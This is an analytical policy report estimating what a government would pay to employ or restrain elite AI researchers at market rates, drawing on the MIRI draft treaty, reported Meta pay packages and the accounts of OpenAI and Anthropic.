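# The cost of keeping elite AI researchers in government-approved institutions at market pay

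## Why oversight of researchers raises a pay question

Under proposals for oversight of AI researchers, a government would track the few people able to build the most advanced AI models and either employ them or restrict their work to places it has approved. The idea appears mostly in policy papers and forum posts, few of which include a cost. Cost matters because companies want the same people, and in 2025 some AI researchers received offers worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

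An *approved institution* here is a laboratory, agency or company where a government permits and oversees work on frontier models (the most capable of their day), or where it moves researchers to do other work. An *elite researcher* is one of the few people whose skill makes a large difference to building a frontier model. A government that wants elite researchers in approved institutions has to match what companies pay, make up for lower pay in other ways, or close off the better-paid jobs.

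### Why governance starts with chips

Most detailed plans for restraining AI rely on controlling hardware. Many of them come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or even 100,000. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives four reasons why chips are convenient to control: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many, they are easy to count, and the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from ASML, as MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement points out. Monitoring a few factories and the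 largest data centres would cover most of the world's AI computing.

Rules of this kind usually set a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order set one of 10²⁶, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and researchers keep finding better algorithms that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even the low end would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most developed proposal for an international halt, would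 ban training above 10²⁴ operations and allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a standard Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's figures, such a cluster would need about two years to reach the training limit. If efficiency triples every year, then four years later the same capability would take one eighty-first of the compute, and the same cluster could reach it in nine days. If efficiency improves sixtyfold every year, the time would fall to twelve days after one year.

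Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. In Barnett's limiting case, someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip, and control through compute would probably stop working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further gaps in compute controls. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, or use little compute to train a model on the outputs of one that took much more. In both cases, the training compute understates what the model can do.

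There are two decent replies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so well-equipped actors should stay ahead and could use their lead to build defences. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so restricting chips may also slow the erosion, though it is hard to say by how much. The lead described in the first reply helps if defenders with better models can contain the harm from a weaker one, but not if any model past a certain capability can do irreparable damage. Scher and colleagues expect that at least some AI-enabled attacks will be too hard to defend against. Someone who disagrees has much less reason to want governments involved in researchers' careers.

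### From chips to people

Once dangerous training no longer needs large, easily noticed amounts of hardware, the remaining scarce input is the knowledge of how to do it. Barnett and Scher therefore treat human expertise as another point of control, and raise the possibility of steering key researchers towards safer work if controlling chips proves insufficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months, and suggests they could enforce those limits by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Oversight is easier because so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

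In other respects people are harder to control than chips. They can move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A few of them might develop a quite different approach to AI on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues accept that such small efforts would be harder to detect than large ones. Automation is a more basic limit. Barnett argues that controls on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do AI research themselves, and AI companies are racing to build such systems. The case for paying people to stay in approved institutions therefore applies only after training becomes cheap and before human skill stops mattering. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it might not exist at all, since automated research could be what makes training cheap.

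### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, is the fullest attempt to put oversight of researchers into legal language. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not yet exist. The agreement relies mainly on controlling chips, but two of its fifteen articles deal with research.

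Article VIII defines "restricted research" as methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, techniques for spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on particular applications such as drug discovery stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. A division of the coalition's technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled", which states must monitor, and "banned", which they must prevent. States also may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The ban would eliminate the jobs of many people who now work on frontier models.

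Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each state assigns a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers near the boundary, tell them where it lies and penalise those who cross it. To reassure each other, the United States and China could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or who now work close to them, place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories, and monitor the researchers' employment status. The draft mentions employment monitoring in only one line of a list and does not explain how it would work. Presumably the aim is to notice when a specialist loses a job or takes one that makes little sense.

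Two of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite involved paying researchers. For monitoring employment, they cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which states set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. They also take from it the lesson that incentives can complement penalties for experts whom the agreement might put out of work. Under Article VIII, they cite Project Overcast, the secret programme that brought German rocket engineers into American employment after the Second World War, as a precedent for "simply paying them well to act in the interest of the state". The ISTC supported people so that they would stay out of weapons work, while Overcast hired people to do what they were already good at. Only the ISTC resembles what the draft agreement would need, because a halt leaves no frontier project to hire researchers for. Scher and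 colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work in a new domain.

The draft sets no total budget and no pay figure for researchers. Under Article III, the members of the executive council, at first the United States and China, will fund the coalition through assessed contributions, on a scale they settle among themselves. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also gave no sum, but it spread the contributions over all member states and allowed voluntary ones for safety research, which might have paid for some displaced researchers' new work. The 2025 draft discusses buying chips from their owners, subsidising their electricity and compensating owners under the US Constitution if the government seizes their property, but it has nothing comparable for researchers who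 lose their careers.

### Earlier proposals to pay researchers to switch

People worried about AI had already suggested much cruder payments. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, discussed a suggestion to give the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Anyone whose solution survived criticism from alignment researchers would get another $100 million. The initial payments would total $1 billion. Most recipients would fail, and the hope was that this would convince them and their colleagues in "capabilities" research (work that makes AI more powerful) that the problem is hard.

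Commenters raised several objections to this. Nobody could settle what counts as a solution, so a thousand researchers might return with reasons for thinking they had one. Employers would resent losing their staff for three months and might threaten to fire anyone who accepted. A million dollars would let some researchers retire or take a long break, and would make any later offer less attractive. Large payments to people in a dangerous field would also reward them for having entered it. One commenter compared this to paying slaveowners to free their slaves. Another replied that Britain had done that, with more success than the United States had with its own approach.

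Some of these objections become advantages when a government is paying. If it only wants researchers to stay away from frontier models, an early retirement is a success. But the worry about rewarding people for entering the field gets worse, because a standing programme would keep paying whoever becomes skilled enough to be dangerous.

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes recruiting a different group: Fields medallists, star programmers and anyone else whom leading alignment researchers would choose for a dream team. It suggests paying them about $5 million for a year's work, and in principle as much as $1 billion, through a fellowship prestigious enough to attract people who do not care much about money. Their employers could also be paid. For example, the University of California, Los Angeles might receive $5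 million and its mathematician Terence Tao $10 million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had objected to this sort of plan. He argued that geniuses from fields with quick, clear feedback may do poorly where feedback is slow, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn also saw a significant risk that the recruits would end up advancing capabilities. No backer came forward, and by March 2023 Colbourn considered a global moratorium more urgent. The plan therefore produced no evidence about the pay needed to recruit such people, and the cases it mentions are only suggestive. Huawei hired four Fields medallists, who stayed close to their earlier research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson moved into alignment, apparently needing only a serious offer from OpenAI. Neither case shows what it takes to move someone whom a company already pays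 well for frontier work.

A 2026 forum proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, relies on a pledge instead of pay. Researchers would promise to pause their work under certain conditions and accept the personal risk.

### Three aims and their prices

How much these schemes cost depends on what the government wants researchers to do. It might want to keep them on an approved frontier project, move them to other work, or pay them to abstain from frontier work and otherwise spend their time as they like.

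In labour economics, a researcher's *outside option* is the best job, legal or illegal, that they could take instead. *Reservation pay* is the lowest pay at which they will accept a given job. It differs from what the outside option pays because of *compensating differentials*, the pay a person gives up for a job's attractions or the extra pay they demand for its drawbacks. Technology companies also pay partly in *equity*, which is shares or rights to shares in the company. Its value moves with the company's, and employees come to own it through *vesting*, usually over several years.

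Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher earns a salary of $500,000 and has just received $6 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years. Staying is worth $2 million a year. An approved institution offers similar frontier work. The researcher would give up $300,000 a year for the public mission but wants $500,000 more to put up with security checks and limits on publishing. The researcher's reservation pay, the least they would accept to move, is then $2.2 million a year. An offer that matched only the salary would fall $1.7 million short. If the company's share price doubles, the value of staying rises to $3.5 million a year and reservation pay to $3.7 million, although neither job has changed.

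Keeping an elite researcher on a frontier project costs market pay. The project may recover some of that cost, and if the approved institution is a private company under government oversight, the company can pay it.

Now suppose the government wants the researcher to leave frontier work for a different job on otherwise identical terms, and the researcher would want another $400,000 a year to do so. Reservation pay rises to $2.6 million, and the new work may bring in no revenue to cover it. If the researcher already fears frontier AI, reservation pay might fall instead.

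Paying the same person to stay out of frontier AI work looks cheaper, but the government gets no work in return. The researcher loses a $2 million salary and frontier work they value at another $400,000 a year. If they can earn, say, $800,000 at a bank, a payment of $1.6 million a year covers the rest of the loss. The government also has to check that the researcher is not building models in secret, and keep paying for as long as the skill remains dangerous.

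These figures apply only if the $2 million job still exists. If a ban removed it, the researcher would compare the government's offer with the bank's $800,000, or with whatever a laboratory abroad or an illegal project would pay.

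## What companies pay top AI researchers

Most published figures for elite researchers' pay come from journalists quoting people who know about an offer. A few describe packages that researchers accepted. Companies' financial accounts are more reliable, but they cover the whole workforce, including salespeople and lawyers.

An accepted package was worth at least the researcher's reservation pay, the least they would accept, while a refused one was worth less than that to the researcher. A rumoured offer with no known outcome shows only what a company may have been willing to pay.

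### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring, largely from rivals, for a new group called Superintelligence Labs. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, attributes this to a need to catch up after a tepid reception for Meta's Llama 4 model. WIRED, in a report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, put the largest offers at up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. According to its sources, Meta made at least ten very high offers to people at OpenAI. One OpenAI employee told WIRED that it would take about that much for them to work at Meta. Several others expected to have more impact by staying at OpenAI.

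Meta disputes the figures. Its spokesman Andy Stone told WIRED that people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages, but he gave no figures. Signing bonuses are part of the dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of around $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Several outlets reported that three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office had received such bonuses, but one of them, Lucas Beyer, called this "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

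Beyer knew his own contract, so his denial deserves more weight than Altman's claim or Stone's, but it covers only the bonus. A researcher could get no signing bonus and still receive $100 million in shares during the first year. Altman would then be roughly right about the amount, though wrong about the form of the pay. Both companies also had reasons to distort the story. Altman was losing staff to Meta, and Meta would not want every later candidate to ask for $100 million.

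Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a degree program at the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed to about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to a New York Times report cited by Axios. Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation models team, joined Meta for a package worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg. Neither contract is public, but both men took the jobs, so these reports are better evidence of a market price than the anonymous offers.

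The largest figure, $1.5 billion, is weaker evidence, and nobody is reliably known to have worked for that much. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous". A Chinese summary of the Journal's later reporting, 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), explains that the total assumed the highest possible bonuses and very strong share performance. Tulloch refused the offer, joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum, and announced his departure in September 2026. Some later coverage describes him as hired for more than $1 billion, which confuses the offer he refused with the one he accepted.

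Companies can also pay for people by buying stakes in their employers. Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, as part of a deal in which it invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Some of that money presumably paid for Wang, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because it also paid for the stake.

### How a package reaches nine figures

Salary is a small part of these totals. At OpenAI, base salaries for AI researchers run from $245,000 to $685,000, according to US hiring data that the technology site dev.ua relays from Business Insider. Lutz gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for research scientists at Meta, with a median of about $400,000, and says that shares and bonuses can double or triple an engineer's total. If the same multiples apply to scientists, a typical one at Meta would receive around $1 million a year, compared with an average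 of $62.5 million a year for Deitke's reported package.

The rest is mostly signing bonuses, performance bonuses and equity, so what a researcher receives can differ widely from the reported value of the package. In an invented example, a four-year package reported as $100 million might consist of a $500,000 annual salary, a $10 million signing bonus, $60 million in shares at today's price and up to $28 million in performance bonuses. The researcher would receive $42 million if the share price halved and they missed every target, or $160 million if the price doubled and they met them all. A researcher who left after a year, with a quarter of the shares vested at today's price and no performance bonus, would receive $25.5 million.

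The value of a package also depends on the type of equity. Shares keep some value as long as the company does, but a stock option, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, is worth nothing if the market price stays below that price. Axios describes Meta's packages as heavily weighted towards options, so that they could lose most of their value if the stock fell. WIRED's sources instead described stock that vested immediately in the first year.

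Immediate vesting is unusual because companies normally use vesting to keep people, and shares no longer give a researcher a reason to stay once they have vested. One likely reason for it is that researchers lose their unvested shares when they leave a company. A new employer has to replace those shares, and the recruit may not want to wait again for the new ones to vest. Part of a large first-year payment may therefore be compensation for the shares the recruit lost.

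### What company accounts show

OpenAI's British subsidiary spent an average of about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, which gives one measure of ordinary pay at a frontier company. Citing the subsidiary's filed accounts, Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that it employed an average of 110 people that year. It spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share awards, and pensions and other benefits brought the total to £258 million. In 2024 the total was £60.7 million, and the company-data site Endole lists 55 employees for that year, which gives £1.1 million each. Headcount and cost per employee therefore both roughly doubled.

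Some of that rise may not come from a higher going rate. Companies usually estimate the value of a share award when they grant it, then spread the cost over the vesting period. If OpenAI's valuation goes up, a later award of the same number of shares is recorded at a higher cost. Fast hiring can also push up the average, because new staff often receive large awards when they join.

The average also includes employees who aren't researchers. The subsidiary sells OpenAI's products in Britain as well as doing research, and it reported research and development costs of £117.8 million, less than half of what it spent on staff. If 40 of the 110 employees were researchers and the other 70 cost £1 million each, the researchers would have cost £4.7 million each. If the other 70 cost £2 million each, the researchers would have cost £2.95 million each. The accounts don't show which figure is closer,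 and they contain even less information about the best-paid few. But there cannot have been many packages like Deitke's in London, because at $1.30 to the pound, one would have taken up nearly a fifth of the whole £258 million.

Shares are also the larger part of pay across OpenAI as a whole. Its roughly 4,000 employees received equity worth an average of $1.5 million each, according to figures from the pay-data firm Equilar reported in CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. After adjusting for inflation, that is seven times what Google's staff received before its 2004 listing and 18 times the average at other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Fore (2026) calls OpenAI's average the highest ever for a technology startup in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

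The newest American figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and listed its shares in November 2026. Its S-1 prospectus gave a headcount of 5,300 at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, uses to calculate that the average employee cost $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. The quarterly statements are unaudited. The average is also slightly too low if the company was growing, because the headcount at the end of the quarter includes people who had not worked the full three months.

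Press reports on the amendment do not give the share awards separately, but they can be estimated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Without stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion. The two results differ by $3.1 billion, and subtracting the $2 billion charge leaves around $1.1 billion for stock. If Kabir's $1.7 billion includes the stock, shares made up about two-thirds of pay at Anthropic, much the same as at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

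The donation scheme cost more in that quarter than the entire pay bill. It benefits employees who plan to give their wealth away, and they would lose that benefit at an approved institution that matched only their pay.

The accounts also understate how rich these employees have become. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that the company's listing was set to make the average employee worth more than $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. For 5,300 people, $40 million each comes to $212 billion, which is 11% to 14% of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion valuation that press reports expected, and a plausible share for staff to own. This total is so much larger than their yearly pay because the accounts record an award at its value on the day of the grant. If the share price then rises thirtyfold, an award recorded at $1 million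 is worth $30 million to the employee.

An approved institution would not have to replace all of that, because employees keep their vested shares when they leave and only the unvested ones count as pay for staying. But someone who already has $40 million has little need for another salary, and may be hard to attract with any sum a government could offer. According to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Anthropic warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values, and it asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

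Converted to yearly amounts, the reported packages are tens of times larger than the averages in the accounts:

| Figure | Amount per person per year | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tulloch's first offer from Meta (Axios) | Up to $250 million | Press report of a refused offer; Meta disputes it |
| Meta's largest offers to OpenAI staff (OODA Loop) | Up to $75 million | Anonymous sources; Meta disputes them |
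| Deitke at Meta (Axios) | $62.5 million | Press report of an accepted package |
| OpenAI's UK staff, 2025 (Ingham) | £2.3 million | Filed accounts, all employees |
| OpenAI staff, equity only (CTech) | $1.5 million | Equilar data, all employees |
| Anthropic staff, third quarter of 2026 (Kabir) | $1.28 million | Unaudited accounts, all employees |

The gap exists partly because a few people do earn far more than their colleagues, and partly because huge offers are more likely to be leaked and reported than offers of $900,000. For costing a programme that covers hundreds of researchers, an average of $1 million to $5 million a year per researcher is probably a better starting point than Deitke's package, with a much higher figure for a handful of people at the top.

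### Why companies pay so much

The usual explanation starts with the computing bill. If a researcher finds a way to get the same result from less compute, the company saves that fraction of what it would have spent:

value of a discovery = efficiency gain × compute budget

Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which is a rate of $22.4 billion a year. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth $224 million a year, and a saving of less than 0.3% would cover a package like Deitke's.

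Gains of this size are not rare in AI. By the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, or about 0.3% a day. A researcher who put a company's methods three or four days ahead would save it about 1% of that compute.

The formula, however, overstates a researcher's value. It counts the whole saving for a full year, when a colleague or a competitor might have found the same trick three months later. In that case the researcher's contribution is worth $25 million on a $10 billion budget. The company also has to set pay before it knows what the researcher will discover. If only one recruit in five makes such a discovery, the expected value of each hire falls to $5 million. And much of the compute bill goes on running finished models for customers, a cost that a better training method may not reduce.

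The compute a researcher saves can also understate their value to a company. The company may prefer to spend the saving on a better model, and the extra revenue from having the best model on the market could be worth much more than the compute. A senior researcher can also stop colleagues from wasting months of computing time on an idea that will not work. Nobody outside the companies has the data to measure these effects, and the companies may not be able to measure them well either.

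The value of a researcher's work only sets a maximum on pay. An employer with no competitors could pay slightly more than the researcher's next best job and keep the rest. Pay approaches the value of the work when a second company with a similar compute budget wants the same person. This fits what happened in the summer of 2025, when a very rich company decided that it was behind and started bidding, although researchers had not become many times more productive. Lutz reports that the offers led OpenAI's leaders to adjust their own pay.

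Competition can push pay above the value of the work. Suppose a researcher's discoveries would save either of two companies $100 million, and the company that fails to hire them would also lose $50 million in sales to the other. Each company is then $150 million better off if it hires the researcher than if its rival does, so each will bid up to that amount. The last $50 million pays only to keep the researcher away from the rival.

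It is hard to say how much of the real premium comes from the wish to weaken a competitor, because the reporting does not separate that motive from the need for experienced people. Meta's offers to OpenAI staff would have served both, since the best experienced people worked for competitors. Whatever the motive, a government trying to hire the same person would have to match the full $150 million for as long as both companies keep bidding.

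### Whether the premium will last

Another explanation is that AI companies pay so much because investors have given them so much money. If so, the premium is weak evidence of what researchers are worth, and it will shrink when investment falls.

OpenAI's recent finances partly fit this view. Its net loss rose eightfold in 2025 as it spent more than $34 billion, including over $19 billion on research and development, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The cost per employee at its British subsidiary doubled that year, which would not have been possible if OpenAI had to cover pay from its profits. Ingham mentions projections that OpenAI will use up almost $280 billion by 2030, so its ability to pay depends on investors continuing to supply money.

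Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, and that its listing then raised another $81.3 billion. The $1.7 billion it spent on staff in the third quarter was about a tenth of its revenue. If it had paid the estimated $1.1 billion of stock in cash, its adjusted profit for the quarter would still have been about $1.4 billion. Anthropic could therefore keep paying this much through a fairly long slump in investment if its customers stayed.

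About two-thirds of the pay is in shares, so cash is probably the wrong thing to watch. Giving employees shares takes no money out of the company, but it reduces the other shareholders' stakes. The premium depends on a high share price. If AI shares fell by half across the industry, the value of researchers' unvested awards would also fall by half, as would what they could earn at other AI companies. If only one company's shares fell, its researchers would be easy to hire away unless it gave them more shares to make up the difference. An approved institution that paid in cash would look much more attractive after an industry-wide crash than it does now.

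Commitments to buy compute could make such a fall worse for staff. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tully finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion committed in seven of the contracts. If sales disappointed, pay would be one of the costs the company could still cut. An efficiency gain would also be worth less to Anthropic, because using less of a data centre saves nothing when the company has to pay for all of it. The gain would be valuable only if Anthropic could sell what the spare capacity produced. Prices are already under some pressure, with discounts and cheaper new models taking about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

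The two explanations overlap, because large compute budgets make good researchers valuable and investors pay for much of the compute. If funding collapsed, researchers would be worth less to the companies, which would also have less money to pay them.

Automation could also change researchers' pay. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently" reach the point that its safety policy describes as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If AI systems do most research on their own, companies will have less reason to outbid each other for people, and the premium could disappear even while the industry is booming. Before that happens, pay might rise further, because a researcher who directs hundreds of capable AI agents gets much more done than one who works alone, and a small difference in judgement between two researchers would then affect much more work.

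## What it would cost a government to match that pay

The yearly cost of employing elite researchers at market rates depends mostly on how many there are and what companies pay them:

annual cost = N × (m − b) + B ÷ T + A

Here N is the number of researchers and m is their annual market pay. b is the money value they place on the job's other attractions, minus its drawbacks, so it lowers the bill unless the drawbacks are larger. B is the cost of replacing the unvested shares they give up by leaving, spread over a contract of T years, and A is the cost of administration.

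Suppose first that b is zero, so the government matches market pay in full, and that no researcher has shares to replace. Suppose also that vetting, managing and monitoring each researcher costs $200,000 a year. That figure is a guess, but it has little effect on the total.

### How many researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors listed for six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3 and 544 for three Chinese models. They then raised the total to allow for Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count, and for other companies.

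A list of contributors can include people who helped briefly and omit people who were already working on the next model. The two longest lists, Gemini's and Llama's, date from 2024, and companies have hired heavily since. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles by the data firm People in AI, which found that Meta lost 785 research scientists in a year, about 19% of its pool. That implies Meta alone had about 4,100 research scientists. Many of them probably do not work on frontier models, and people write their own profiles, but 5,000 could well be too low. However, a fifth of the contributors in the count worked on Chinese models, and a Western government would probably not be paying them.

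Scher and colleagues also say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They rely on David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. In August 2025 Heath asked Luan, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, how many people in the world could conceive and train a whole frontier model. Luan said he would trust probably "sub-150" people with a giant amount of compute. He added that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable if they worked alongside enough of the 150, and that the total was probably under 1,000.

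This estimate comes from one well-placed person, who gave it in conversation without naming the researchers, so a government would have to identify the 150 people itself. If only half of the people it hired belonged to the group, it would need 300 contracts to cover all 150.

### Three cases

| Researchers | Pay per person per year | Pay bill | Administration | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
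| 150 | $62.5 million | $9.4 billion | $0.03 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 500 | $10 million | $5 billion | $0.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 5,000 | $3.05 million | $15.25 billion | $1 billion | $16.25 billion |

The 150 researchers each receive what Matt Deitke reportedly accepted from Meta. The 500 each receive $10 million, an assumed figure between the few huge packages and the averages in company accounts. The figure for each of the 5,000 is the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025, £2.3 million, converted at $1.30 to the pound.

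The cases overlap, since the 150 are presumably also among the 5,000. Paying everyone, with the top 150 and the next 500 at the higher rates, would cost a government about $27.6 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the British average already includes some very well-paid people.

In the 150-person case, the total depends most on pay per person. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a ballpark figure of over $30 million a year for the most sought-after researchers. At $30 million each, the bill falls to $4.5 billion a year. If all 150 demanded $250 million a year, the most that Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, it would be $37.5 billion. Headcount has a smaller effect. At $62.5 million each, the bill ranges from $6.3 billion for 100 people to $18.8 billion for 300.

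Headcount and average pay affect the bill for 5,000 people about equally. Paying only the 2,708 listed contributors would cost $8.3 billion, and paying 10,000 people would cost $30.5 billion. If average pay were $1.28 million, as at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, 5,000 people would cost $6.4 billion, and at $5 million they would cost $25 billion. Administration makes little difference in any of these cases. Non-financial benefits could make a larger difference, since a researcher willing to take the job for a fifth less pay would cost a fifth less.

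### Buying out unvested shares

Rising share prices could add more than any of this. Share awards at OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged about $2 million per employee in 2025, by Ingham's figures. Suppose a researcher there received an $8 million grant a year ago, vesting in equal parts over four years. Three-quarters of it, worth $6 million at the original price, has not yet vested. If the share price has since doubled, the researcher would lose $12 million by leaving.

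The government has to add only $6 million of the $12 million to market pay as a buyout. The $3.05 million it already offers each year includes $2 million in place of shares, which covers the other $6 million over the three years left on the old grant. Spread over those three years, the buyout adds $2 million a year and brings the researcher's annual cost to $5.05 million. The buyout would be zero if the share price had not changed, and $54 million, or $18 million a year, if it had risen tenfold.

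If all 5,000 researchers held shares that had doubled, the buyouts would add $10 billion a year. In the 150-person case, adding a buyout could count the same loss twice, because a package like Deitke's may already compensate the recruit for whatever they left behind.

Researchers may not value their shares at the official price either. OpenAI is not listed, so its employees can sell only when the company arranges a sale. 宁明亮Seerning reports that more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and that 75 reached the limit of $30 million each. Employees waiting to sell might accept $9 million in cash for shares worth $12 million on paper. But when Anthropic arranged a sale in April 2026, its staff were reluctant to sell, presumably because they expected the price to rise, so they would want more than the current value. A government that could wait would do best to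 approach people just after a large part of their shares had vested.

### Net cost and real resources

If these researchers moved to government jobs at the same pay, the US federal budget would be worse off by the full $9.4 billion pay bill. The Treasury would collect about $3.5 billion of that in income tax, at the top federal rate of 37%, but this would not reduce the cost to $5.9 billion, because the researchers already pay the same tax on what companies give them.

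The $3.5 billion is a real saving only if the government would otherwise have lost that tax, or if companies spend the money they save on higher pay for other people. If companies keep that money as profit, corporate tax at 21% could return up to $2 billion, but only if they have taxable profits. OpenAI, for example, spent far more in 2025 than its revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

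For the country as a whole, most of the bill is a transfer from taxpayers to researchers. It uses no more labour or equipment than paying the same people $500,000 would. But the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. Estimates of that loss vary widely. Assuming it is 25 cents per dollar raised, raising $9.4 billion costs the economy about $2.3 billion.

Moving researchers off frontier work also loses what they would have produced there. Their pay may be a poor measure of that loss. Epoch AI suggests that racing between companies could push pay well above the social value of the work, much as financial traders spend huge sums to be slightly faster than each other. People who think frontier AI is dangerous would count losing some of that work as a benefit, while those who expect it to cure diseases would value the loss at much more than the researchers' pay.

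### Compared with existing budgets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, received a regular budget of $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026 and another $3.9 billion from a separate law, according to the Department of Energy. Paying 150 researchers would cost 37% of the regular budget. The department has requested $7.4 billion more for 2027, and that increase alone would cover the 500-person case.

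A closer comparison is the NNSA's work against nuclear proliferation, which aims to keep dangerous materials and expertise from spreading. It has a budget of $2.4 billion, a quarter of what the 150 researchers would cost. The NNSA also has $525 million for the salaries and expenses of its federal employees, enough for eight researchers at $62.5 million. (Contractors employ most of the people who design and build the weapons, so their pay comes out of other parts of the budget.)

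Scientific and AI safety bodies have much smaller budgets. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, costs its member states a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so the 150-person case would cost several times as much. In 2023, Britain set up the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, with £100 million, enough to pay two people at Deitke's rate for a year.

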